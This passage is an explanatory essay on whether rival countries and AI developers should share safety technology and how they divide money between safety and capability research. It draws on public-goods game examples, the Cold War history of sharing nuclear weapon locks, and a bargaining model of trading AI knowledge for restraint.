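# Sharing AI Safety Technology Between Countries and Dividing Money Between Capability and Safety Research

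## What is shared, what is funded, and why the two questions are linked

AI safety technology consists of the methods, tools and know-how that make an AI system less likely to cause harm, or that show whether it will. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Governments fund both, as do frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI models. Each must decide whether to give its safety technology to competitors, and what fraction of its budget, staff or computing power should go to safety research. This fraction is its safety share. The main competitors are the United States and China among states, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among companies.

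### Safety work, capability work and the overlap

A method for proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model is a clear case of safety technology. If two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors could use it for verification, checking that a claim about an AI system or about compliance with an agreement is true without having to trust the party making it. The method does not make the model more capable, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges that it probably has no bearing on what the most advanced systems can do.

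Deep residual networks are a clear case of capability research because nothing in their design concerns harm. Neural networks used to become hard to train when engineers stacked many layers. In 2015 Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China, added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which let engineers train far deeper networks.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) serves both safety and capability. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers use RLHF to reduce harmful answers, but it also makes models more useful. A capability gain that is a side effect of safety work is called a capability spillover. Testing can also produce spillovers. To find the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities, testers have to draw out its best performance,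 and one early technique was to tell the model to think step by step. Bucknall and colleagues note that this instruction improved results on many tasks and that developers have since added it to the standing instructions of some models.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, tried to sort the whole field this way. They count content monitoring, incident procedures, audit tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls as separable from capability. They count alignment research (work on making systems act as their designers intend) and reliability improvements as entangled with it. Testing frameworks appear on both lists because some tests need sophisticated AI reasoning to run. So the name of a research area doesn't establish whether the work is separable from capability, and neither does the name of the team. According to *Safetywashing*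 (2024), work from safety teams often counts as safety-relevant by default, and researchers have a reason to describe capability gains as safety when they apply for grants. A published safety share may therefore be too high. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already proposed judging work by whether it improves safety relative to general capability.

### What can pass from one party to another

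Safety technology travels in several forms, and they differ in how much they reveal about the sender.

- Papers describe a method, and anyone with the skill and the equipment can then try to reproduce it.
- Code saves the reader that labour. The British government's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks) publishes a testing platform called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has one called Project Moonshot.
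- Test sets are collections of questions or tasks that measure a model's behaviour. Some are harmless to share, such as tests for false or biased answers. Tests of a model's ability to mount cyberattacks can contain information that a government keeps secret.
- Incident reports tell others what went wrong, or nearly did. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that members of a reporting scheme agree in advance on what is in scope, and protect sensitive details through access tiers and limits on use.
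- Engineers' know-how is partly tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down in full and which passes between people who work together. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests dual appointments, so that safety researchers from leading laboratories also work in a joint international project.
- Access to a model lets outsiders test it themselves. It exposes the developer most, since a visitor with privileged access could also tamper with the system or steal from it.

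The form in which safety technology is shared partly determines who receives it. A published paper or public code library is available to everyone, including rivals and criminals. Incident reports can be limited to a group of members, and governments have so far tested models jointly mostly with allies. Some of these channels barely exist yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

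People often use the words coordination, collaboration and cooperation loosely. Bucknall and colleagues use coordination to mean that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals that each pursues independently. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed shared intentions for AI without setting up any joint work. Collaboration means pursuing a shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together. Cooperation covers both. They also count it as cooperation when a leading country gives a technology away out of self-interest, although only one side acts and neither narrower term fits well.

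### Why a competitor's safety is worth something

An AI system that malfunctions in one country, or that a criminal misuses there, can do damage in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes from this that competitors have an interest in sharing certain safety research and information. It adds that a few prominent accidents anywhere could create enough unease to deprive everyone of the technology's benefits. If that is right, a country gains when its rival's systems become safer. Sharing is also an inexpensive way to make them safer, because copying a method usually costs much less than inventing it.

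The Singapore text compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but still collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison holds for work like incident reporting or agreed risk thresholds. It is weaker for a technique like RLHF, which makes the recipient's product better as well as safer. The text limits its claim to areas outside sensitive intellectual property.

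Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everybody else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A good with both properties, such as a stable climate, is a public good. A low risk of AI catastrophe would be a public good because it would protect every country, including those that paid nothing towards it. A safety method is also non-rival, since any number of developers can use it at once, but its inventor can exclude others by keeping it secret, and gives up that power by sharing it. Economists call this a club good, and another example is a journal that only subscribers can read.

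Blomquist and colleagues describe free riding, the usual problem with funding public goods. Each actor hopes to benefit from the others' spending and so spends too little itself.

### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B each expect AI accidents to cost them $20 billion over the coming years, $10 billion from systems at home and $10 billion from systems in the other country. Each can fund one safety project for $10 billion. The two projects produce different methods, and their effects add up. When a country uses a method, the damage its systems are expected to cause falls by $4 billion for each country. If the inventor shares the method, both countries use it, and each country's expected loss falls by $8 billion.

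The table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars, assuming that both share whatever they produce.

| | B funds its project | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A funds its project | A +6, B +6 | A −2, B +8 |
| A does not | A +8, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

A project costs its funder $10 billion and returns $8 billion to each country, or $16 billion in total. If B funds its project, A gains $6 billion by funding its own and $8 billion by staying out. If B does not, A loses $2 billion by funding and breaks even by staying out. A therefore does better to stay out whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither country funds its project, and each forgoes the $6 billion it would have gained if both had.

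The figures are invented, but the result requires only that the cost be above the funder's own benefit and below the joint benefit. There is reason to think that real safety research often meets this condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, or are delayed or hard to trace, so the company that could prevent them saves little by doing so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and that much of its benefit goes to others, which is the usual argument for public research grants.

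*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is a partial exception. It models one provider of an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, since a safer product helps each of them against its competitors. But Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. Customers can punish a firm for such errors, but it is much less clear that they could do so for a disaster that hits everyone.

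All of this is theory. The Singapore document reports that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, which fits the prediction, but a large gap alone doesn't prove that safety spending is too low. Proving that would require an estimate of what the next dollar of safety research buys, and proposals for a fixed safety share need the same estimate.

The pessimistic result isn't inevitable either. In laboratory games with this structure, people usually contribute something, and they contribute more when they can see what others give. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country no longer gains by racing against a cautious rival if it counts the catastrophes that would also strike the winner and doubts that winning brings lasting dominance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms and finds that faster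 progress in safety makes it more likely that both hold back.

### How sharing changes the funding decision

If both countries in the example keep their methods secret, each method is used in only one country and saves each country 4. If both fund their projects, each spends 10 and gets 8, which leaves it 2 worse off than if neither had funded anything. The research is worth its cost when the methods are shared, but under secrecy it isn't, even if the countries agree perfectly on who pays.

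Sharing can even give a selfish country a reason to pay for research alone. Suppose the project costs $6 billion instead of $10 billion. A country that keeps the result to itself spends $6 billion to save $4 billion, but it saves $8 billion if it gives the method to its rival and can count on the rival to use it. Economists, following Mancur Olson, call a group "privileged" when some member gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever the others do, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may sometimes be in that position. If the project costs between $8 billion and $16 billion, it is still worth doing, but neither country gains by paying alone, so somebody has to get both to pay.

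Sharing can also weaken the motive to spend. Suppose each project costs only $3 billion and both would find the same method. Under secrecy, each country funds its own project because spending $3 billion saves it $4 billion. Once A knows that B will publish, A can wait, because a second copy of the same method adds nothing. Funding one project instead of two saves money if that project succeeds, but each country may wait for the other, or the only attempt may fail. Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies might invest less in safety if everyone expected them to give the results away. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* raises the same concern about a joint international laboratory, which could lead the top developers to cut their own safety research.

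Capability spillover also discourages both sharing and funding. In the original example, once A has paid for its method, giving it to B brings A another $4 billion of protection. If the method also makes B's systems stronger, and A counts that as a $5 billion loss, A will keep the method at home. The project then returns $4 billion to A instead of $8 billion, so A has less reason to fund it. The $4 billion gain from sharing would be smaller if B responded to safer systems by taking more risks with them, a reaction known as risk compensation. A would also have to subtract any losses from sabotage and leaks of sensitive information, which Bucknall and colleagues also list among the risks of cooperation.

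How far money and sharing can substitute for each other depends on the kind of risk. Some problems need a single breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. For these, it makes sense to concentrate funds on the best research groups and share the result afterwards. Common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many countries, and developers can move to countries that don't take part. Other risks depend on whoever has the weakest protection, as when a disease starts in one country and spreads to others. For these risks, spending another billion dollars at the most careful laboratory may provide less protection than sharing an existing method with the least careful one, which may well be in a rival country.

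## How the United States shared nuclear weapon safety with rivals, 1961 to 2007

During the Cold War the United States had a selfish reason to make Soviet nuclear weapons safer. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders. By the early 1960s American engineers had a partial remedy, the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. The United States soon passed the idea on to the Soviet Union. It later refused to give PALs to China and Pakistan but shared more complicated warhead safety technology with Russia.

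Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares these four episodes in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which draws on archives and 20 interviews. He argues that Washington's willingness to help only partly explains the outcomes, because some safety technology is hard to hand over even when the giver is willing. In his account, the outcome also depends on how complicated the technology is and how much the two countries' scientists trust each other.

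### Early locks and built-in locks

American officials first wanted PALs to stop allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. Around 1960, a team inspecting NATO bases found fully armed aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry controlling the bombs. The sentry at a German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

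The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. The first electromechanical model took a four-digit code, which the crew entered through a portable device that plugged into the weapon. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. A worse weakness was that the lock sat on the weapon's electrical circuits, where a competent technician could run a wire around it. Still, it was much better than a sentry, and any country that can build a bomb can also build a coded switch into the firing circuit and keep the code somewhere else.

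In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on how to stop people from bypassing the locks on nuclear weapons. They tried to make the weapon useless to anyone who interfered with it, rather than make the lock indestructible, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later permissive action links (PALs) take codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. Designers buried them deep inside the warhead, and in some cases added a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anyone pierces it, so that it has to go back to the factory. Specialists in the 1980s believed that even a national laboratory with a full set of drawings couldn't set off such a weapon without the code. The United States was slow to install these locks, and in 1981 about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones.

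Engineers cannot add a PAL of the later kind to a finished bomb. Its designers have to know how the explosives, wiring and power supply fit together, and where an intruder could reach them. The mechanism must stop a thief but always work for an authorised crew, even after years in storage, which is hard to achieve. In one American submarine warhead, the crew's equipment was supposed to pull out a safety wire before use. The wire tended to break after long storage, and for a time much of the submarine fleet carried defective warheads.

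Drawings of the final design leave out most of what engineers learn from failures, such as which tests to trust, which materials age badly, and which shortcuts an attacker would look for. To pass on this tacit knowledge, the two countries have to work together on a particular design, which requires trust on both sides. The recipient has to reveal how its weapon works and believe that the helper hasn't hidden anything in the lock. The helper reveals something about its own warheads, and perhaps about how to defeat their locks.

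### The Soviet Union got an idea and Russia got know-how

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the PAL in a speech in December 1962. The subject came up again at a meeting in Chicago and at the 1963 Pugwash conference, one of a series of informal meetings where scientists from both blocs discussed the danger of nuclear war. Ding traces the transfer through these three occasions. Soviet engineers could use the principle to design their own switch, so the transfer did not require American access to Soviet warheads or Soviet trust in American components.

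It is harder to say how much difference this made, because the idea was simple enough that Soviet designers might have thought of it themselves. But the United States gave up almost nothing by sharing it, so even a modest chance of preventing an unauthorised launch would have justified sharing it.

The problem grew much larger after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving Russia's nuclear complex with little money and demoralised staff. The American response included the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons and keep weapons scientists in peaceful work. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credits the programme with eliminating more than 7,000 nuclear warheads and bringing more than 100,000 former Soviet scientists into joint research with the West.

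Much of this work consisted of paying for fences, transport and salaries, but the safety of the warheads themselves was up to their designers. In 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which allowed their weapons laboratories to trade technical information on warhead safety. Ding follows the exchange to 2007 and counts it as a successful transfer of complex technology.

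American and Russian laboratory scientists had been working together since 1992. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the programme, describes it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* as a collaboration between peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each side had people who could understand what the other was describing. In his experience, joint work in basic science came first, and the trust it created made it possible to work on more sensitive subjects.

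### China asked for PALs

Ding's Chinese case covers 1990 to 1999, but China had asked for help before then. In 1982 Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took their request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) didn't allow it. Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted.

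China did have a safety problem. In a 1994 paper for the department, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that the Chinese relied mainly on strict operating procedures and much less on safe design. Their warheads apparently weren't "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack explosives that are harder to detonate by accident.

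The two countries' scientists also had plenty of contact. Ding counts nine trips by American scientists during the decade, and the Chinese repeatedly asked for help. In 1990 a group from Los Alamos and the Department of Energy toured several weapons sites, although its hosts knew that three of the five visitors worked on intelligence analysis. In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the main weapons institute in Mianyang, where the Chinese expressed particular interest in working on weapon safety and security. Hecker proposed starting with basic science, as in Russia, and including weapon safety among the first subjects.

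The State Department instead confined the programme to nonproliferation and the control of nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. According to Hecker, most officials in Washington were worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos had to work in the approved areas, and so lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. In June 1998, the two countries still held a joint demonstration of systems for protecting nuclear materials, at a civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans hoped that its success would let them return to work on weapon safety.

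In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated, and its 1999 report, known as the Cox report, concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had spied, but thought it more likely that China had used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, because of their potential value for safety, but few people heeded this advice in the uproar. Beijing broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years, and Congress and the agencies strongly discouraged contact from the American side.

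Little of the difficulty in trying to restart the work was technical. The Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but never to "beneficial", and the letter was never sent.

Cooperation on civilian nuclear security went better. American and Chinese institutes secured radioactive materials before the 2008 Beijing Olympics and later set up a nuclear security training centre outside the city. Hecker believes that Chinese weapons sites eventually benefited too, by learning from China's civilian institutes. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that competition between the two countries has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts met unofficially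 at the centre in July 2026.

### Pakistan got guards and gates

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had a military coup in 1999. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a bomb, and they began a secret programme to prevent it. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan’s Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010) puts the programme's cost at about $100 million, roughly one percent of all American aid to Pakistan over the period.

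The money paid for intrusion detectors, equipment to track nuclear material, and training. Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home and trained others. American advice also helped Pakistan set up a system for screening people who work with nuclear weapons. Throughout, Pakistan kept Americans away from the sites and didn't tell them where the equipment went. Detectors work under those conditions, but a PAL is harder to share that way because it has to fit inside a warhead.

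At least twice, after the 1998 tests and again in 2001, officials in Washington debated whether to share more with Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes the *New York Times* reporters David Sanger and William Broad, who wrote that many government nuclear experts wanted to offer PALs. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would break the NPT and American law, and some feared that it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their arsenal.

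Lewis thinks the Pakistanis may also have had a more ordinary worry, that the discussions would reveal secret details of their weapons. Still, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, leading scientists from both countries had met in a liaison committee in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for its arsenal.

Pakistan also developed its own coded controls, which its officials described as functionally equivalent to PALs. Lewis doubts this. The controls probably let a pilot or missile crew arm the weapon with a code, but he sees no sign of the tamper resistance that defines a modern PAL.

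### Ding's explanation

Following Ding's theory, this table sorts the episodes by the complexity of the technology and the strength of the ties between the two scientific communities.

| | Weak ties | Strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Transfer is feasible: Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Transfer is easiest |
| Complex technology | Transfer fails: China, 1990–99; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Transfer is feasible: Russia, 1994–2007 |

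A country willing to share a simple technology needs little more than an opportunity to describe it. Sharing a complex one requires long contact between specialists, and without that contact even a willing country may fail. The basic aid to Pakistan fits the upper left of the table, so the theory can explain why Pakistan got detectors but no PALs. Washington's concern about Pakistani security does not easily explain this difference by itself, since the fear of a stolen bomb was a reason to provide both.

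The theory also fits what the two countries that did not get the help they wanted managed on their own. The principle of the PAL had been public since 1962, and Pakistan could make its own coded control. It apparently lacked the tamper-resistant version, which is the part Ding expects to be hard to pass on.

### Was feasibility really the obstacle?

There are only four cases, Ding selected them, and the United States is the giver in all of them. The more serious problem is that another explanation fits the same outcomes.

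| Episode | Attitude in Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Willing to share the idea | Idea passed on |
| China, 1990–99 | Unwilling to share PALs | No PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Willing to give basic aid, unwilling to share PALs | Basic aid, no PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Willing to exchange warhead safety technology | Complex technology shared |

Washington's attitude toward sharing predicts the result in every case, even if tacit knowledge is ignored. China and Pakistan had weak ties to American weapons designers and were also refused, so their cases can't show which obstacle alone would have been enough to prevent sharing. In 1982 the Department of Energy turned China down before anyone had attempted a transfer.

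Hecker's account makes the political explanation look stronger in China's case. Los Alamos had contacts with Chinese weapons scientists and lost them because officials narrowed the programme. The weak ties that Ding treats as a cause were therefore partly a result of American policy. Hecker advocated the programme and has reason to blame the bureaucracy for its failure, but he describes a specific sequence of events, and technical complexity does not easily explain the dispute over General Qian's letter.

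Legal restrictions probably mattered less than officials claimed. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which China did in 1964. The treaty was thus a poor reason to refuse China a lock, though a better reason to refuse Pakistan, which first tested in 1998. American law also restricted sharing, but Lewis points out that determined administrations have found ways around such restrictions. In the 1970s the Nixon administration exchanged information on warhead safety and security with France, which hadn't signed the NPT.

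The French arrangement is also the closest thing to a test of Ding's argument outside its four cases. French experts described their ideas, and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. This let engineers pass on some of their judgement without handing over designs, and it avoided the legal obstacle. But France was an ally and apparently disclosed a good deal about its own weapons, which Pakistan would hardly have agreed to do. So even if Washington had said yes in 2001, there is a fair chance the transfer would have failed for the reasons Ding gives.

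The 1994 Los Alamos paper suggested that China could already have received help with PALs from Russia, whose weapons institutes began working with Chinese ones in 1992. This would fit Ding's theory, since these ties became close and lasted for decades. But it is only a guess, and Hecker reports that Russian open sources describe plenty of joint weapons-related science but contain very little about safety or security.

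The complexity of PALs also affected the politics of sharing them. Officials feared that PALs would teach Pakistan about American weaponry, and according to Sanger and Broad, the Clinton administration withheld them from China in the early 1990s for the same reason. Officials could not have had this fear about a four-digit switch. A more complex technology reveals more, so a cautious government is less willing to share it. This supports a weaker version of Ding's claim, that sharing a more complex technology requires more trust and gives away more secrets. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim, that Washington wanted to give PALs to China or Pakistan and found that it couldn't.

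### Would safer weapons have made the world safer?

Some critics opposed sharing regardless of whether it was feasible, because they worried that it rewarded proliferation and that other governments would notice. Under the NPT, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Pakistan did not join the treaty, built a bomb and then received help keeping it safe.

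The reply was that the weapons already existed, and a stolen one would be just as destructive even if Washington had refused to help in order to discourage proliferation. Detectors and guards don't add to an arsenal, and $100 million is a small reward for a state that has paid for a nuclear programme and endured sanctions. But the worry has some substance. Lewis notes that Pakistani leaders could use American anxiety about their weapons as leverage on other issues, and that the danger of theft is part of why the United States gives Pakistan so much aid and helps to mediate its disputes with India.

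The other objection was that Pakistan might take more risks if its weapons had locks. In peacetime it stored the nuclear cores of its weapons apart from the other components, which is safe but makes the weapons slower to use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American policymakers expected better control to encourage a higher state of readiness, and thought the overall danger might increase. It compares this to a driver who goes faster after getting better seatbelts and brakes. American history offers some support for this concern, since the US military resisted PALs for years and accepted them partly because locked weapons could be dispersed more freely in a crisis.

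The objection holds only if the PAL increases Pakistan's time on alert by a larger factor than it reduces the risk of each day. Suppose, for illustration, that each day on alert carries 10 units of risk: 8 from theft or unauthorised use, and 2 from a mistaken order by the country's leaders. A good PAL might cut the 8 to 1, but it would not reduce the 2, because the leaders have the code. Each day on alert would then carry 3 units. If Pakistan used to spend 10 days a year on alert, its total risk would rise only if it now spent more than 33. A moderate increase in readiness would therefore leave Pakistan safer than before, but a move to permanent alert would not.

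Nobody knows how Pakistan would have reacted. PALs would have been most useful in the situation Lewis considers most dangerous, when Pakistan assembles its weapons during a crisis with India and sends them into the field under fairly junior officers. Pakistan planned for this anyway, to keep its weapons from being destroyed on the ground, so it might well have happened with or without PALs. The case for withholding them is therefore weaker than the seatbelt comparison suggests.

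Lewis was more concerned that security aid could frighten Pakistan into raising its alert levels. If Pakistani officials believed their talks with Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might disperse the weapons early to protect them from an American raid or an Indian strike. They might even keep a few assembled and unrecorded. He therefore advised Washington to respect the limits Pakistan set on cooperation, and saw no need to give Pakistan detailed PAL designs.

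### Early and later PALs in AI

Some AI safety measures resemble the early PAL, in that a competent rival can use them after hearing a description. Examples include a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), a form for reporting incidents, and a list of dangerous abilities that should halt a release. A country can explain these measures without exposing its AI systems. RAND recommends that the United States focus on such topics with China, and says it could also learn from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting.

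The closest AI counterpart to the later PAL would be a safeguard that stays in place even when someone who has the whole model tries to remove it. Like a tamper-resistant lock, it has to fit the system it protects. An outsider who helped to build one would probably need to know how the developer trained the model and where its defences fail, and the developer would have to trust that the outsider had not left a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues count both leaks of such information and sabotage among the risks of cooperation.

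Many methods lie in between. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is easy to explain in principle but takes experience to do well. RAND objects to sharing it because the same training can make a model follow Communist Party ideology as readily as values that Americans would support. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into the internal workings of models has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. A PAL had no comparable use, since a lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield. RAND also applies the seatbelt argument to AI, arguing that more reliable systems would be put to more military and other critical uses.

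Tacit knowledge is probably a smaller barrier in AI than it was for warheads. Engineers can send working code, and a copy runs exactly like the original, whereas nobody could send a working PAL without sending hardware. China's AI researchers are also much closer to their American counterparts than its weapons designers were in 1994, when China had carried out only about 40 nuclear tests. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of the same methods, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. If so, unwillingness to share is likely to be a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty for many AI methods. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), including Ding, examine where the two governments might be willing, looking for subjects on which talks could be productive despite the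 rivalry.

The Chinese case shows a risk in methods that need long contact between engineers. Hecker came to think that Chinese visitors to American laboratories were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised research, tied experiments to computer models and trained young scientists. China later rebuilt its weapons institute along similar lines. Hecker still thinks the cooperation was right, and stresses that China did most of this by itself. Engineers who spend months together on an AI safeguard would likewise pick up each other's ways of running experiments and finding faults, which are just as useful for capability research. The French procedure would limit this, because the helper only comments on the other side's plans. But a Chinese developer would have to show its plans to an American one, or the reverse, and would get little more than a yes or no in return.

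## Sharing technology in return for restraint: the nuclear energy bargain

American officials cited the NPT when they refused to give coded locks to China and Pakistan, but the treaty also obliges its members to share nuclear technology. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return for this restraint, Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. Most of what suppliers share is capability, such as reactors and the skill to run them.

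The idea comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" initiative, which *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* describes as a grand bargain of oversight in exchange for access. The IAEA followed in 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The rules are now extensive, and 178 countries belong to the agency.

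By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty would ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it, but they offered those states little in return. Many governments objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. In 1958, American intelligence had judged that several of the objecting countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 included a promise of civilian nuclear technology.

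### A model of the bargain

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether two states competing over AI could make a similar trade with nobody to enforce it. In the model, a leader and a laggard each have a stock of basic AI knowledge, and the difference between the stocks is the gap. In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a misused system, that hurts both states regardless of which one caused it. At the end of the round, the state that is ahead can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

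Each unit of knowledge yields a fixed benefit in every round. Two states that both have the unit split the benefit, while a state that alone has it keeps the full amount. The race ends when a state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that occurs at some unknown level of knowledge. The first state to reach it receives a prize in every later round, and the other incurs a penalty.

Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and they race. The leader becomes certain to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer failures from one research programme instead of two.

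The pact does not slow the leader, and the laggard must accept losing the main prize. The model also leaves out the possibility that the winner's transformative AI could itself go wrong. So the pact would reduce the damage done before transformative AI arrives, but anyone mainly worried about that final system would need a different agreement.

### How large the gap can be

The pact holds the gap constant, so the future gains from keeping the pact are the same whether the laggard is one step behind or ten, but the gains from racing depend on the gap. A laggard far behind has little chance of winning, so it accepts the pact if the gap is at least some minimum. A leader far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it keeps the pact only if the gap is no more than some maximum. A deal is possible if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

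Stafford and Trager give an example in which research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each round, and each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. Each active research programme causes both states expected damage of 0.25 per round. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per round, or 0.45 to each state if they share it. The winner of the race gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. Both states value the next round at 95% of the current one, so a gain of 1 in every later round is worth 19 today.

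For the laggard, a round of the pact has three parts:

- There is a 36% chance of receiving a unit of knowledge, which is worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55. This adds 3.08 on average.
- There is a 4% chance that the leader wins, which costs 4 × 19 = 76. This subtracts 3.04.
- The leader's failures subtract 0.25.

The total is about −0.21 per round. With a 96% chance that the pact survives each round, the discounted expected loss adds up to 2.4. The laggard still accepts the pact if racing would be worse.

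By the same calculation, the pact is worth 37.2 to the leader. After a discovery, the leader has to give up half the income from one unit, a loss of 9, so sharing leaves it with 28.2. The table compares these values with the value of racing. All figures exclude income from knowledge each state already had when it chose.

| Gap | Laggard: pact | Laggard: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold and race | Outcome |
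|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 | Laggard breaks the pact |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | Pact holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 | Leader breaks the pact |

At any gap above 3 the leader also prefers to race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Lower stakes can make the deal impossible, because the leader will share technology to avoid a race only if it is worried enough about losing. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but racing is worth 29.4 to the leader even at a gap of 1, so the leader never shares.

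Whether a deal is possible also depends on the benefit of ordinary advances. If the benefit is small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, and if it is very large, no deal is possible at any gap. In the middle range, Stafford and Trager find that a deal is possible at some gaps when discoveries come often, the stakes are high and any single discovery is unlikely to be transformative.

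That list is fairly demanding, and in the example only one gap works. Nobody can measure the distance between two countries' AI programmes in equal steps. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. This avoids counting discoveries, but neither government would learn from it whether the gap is in the right range.

### Why pay with technology?

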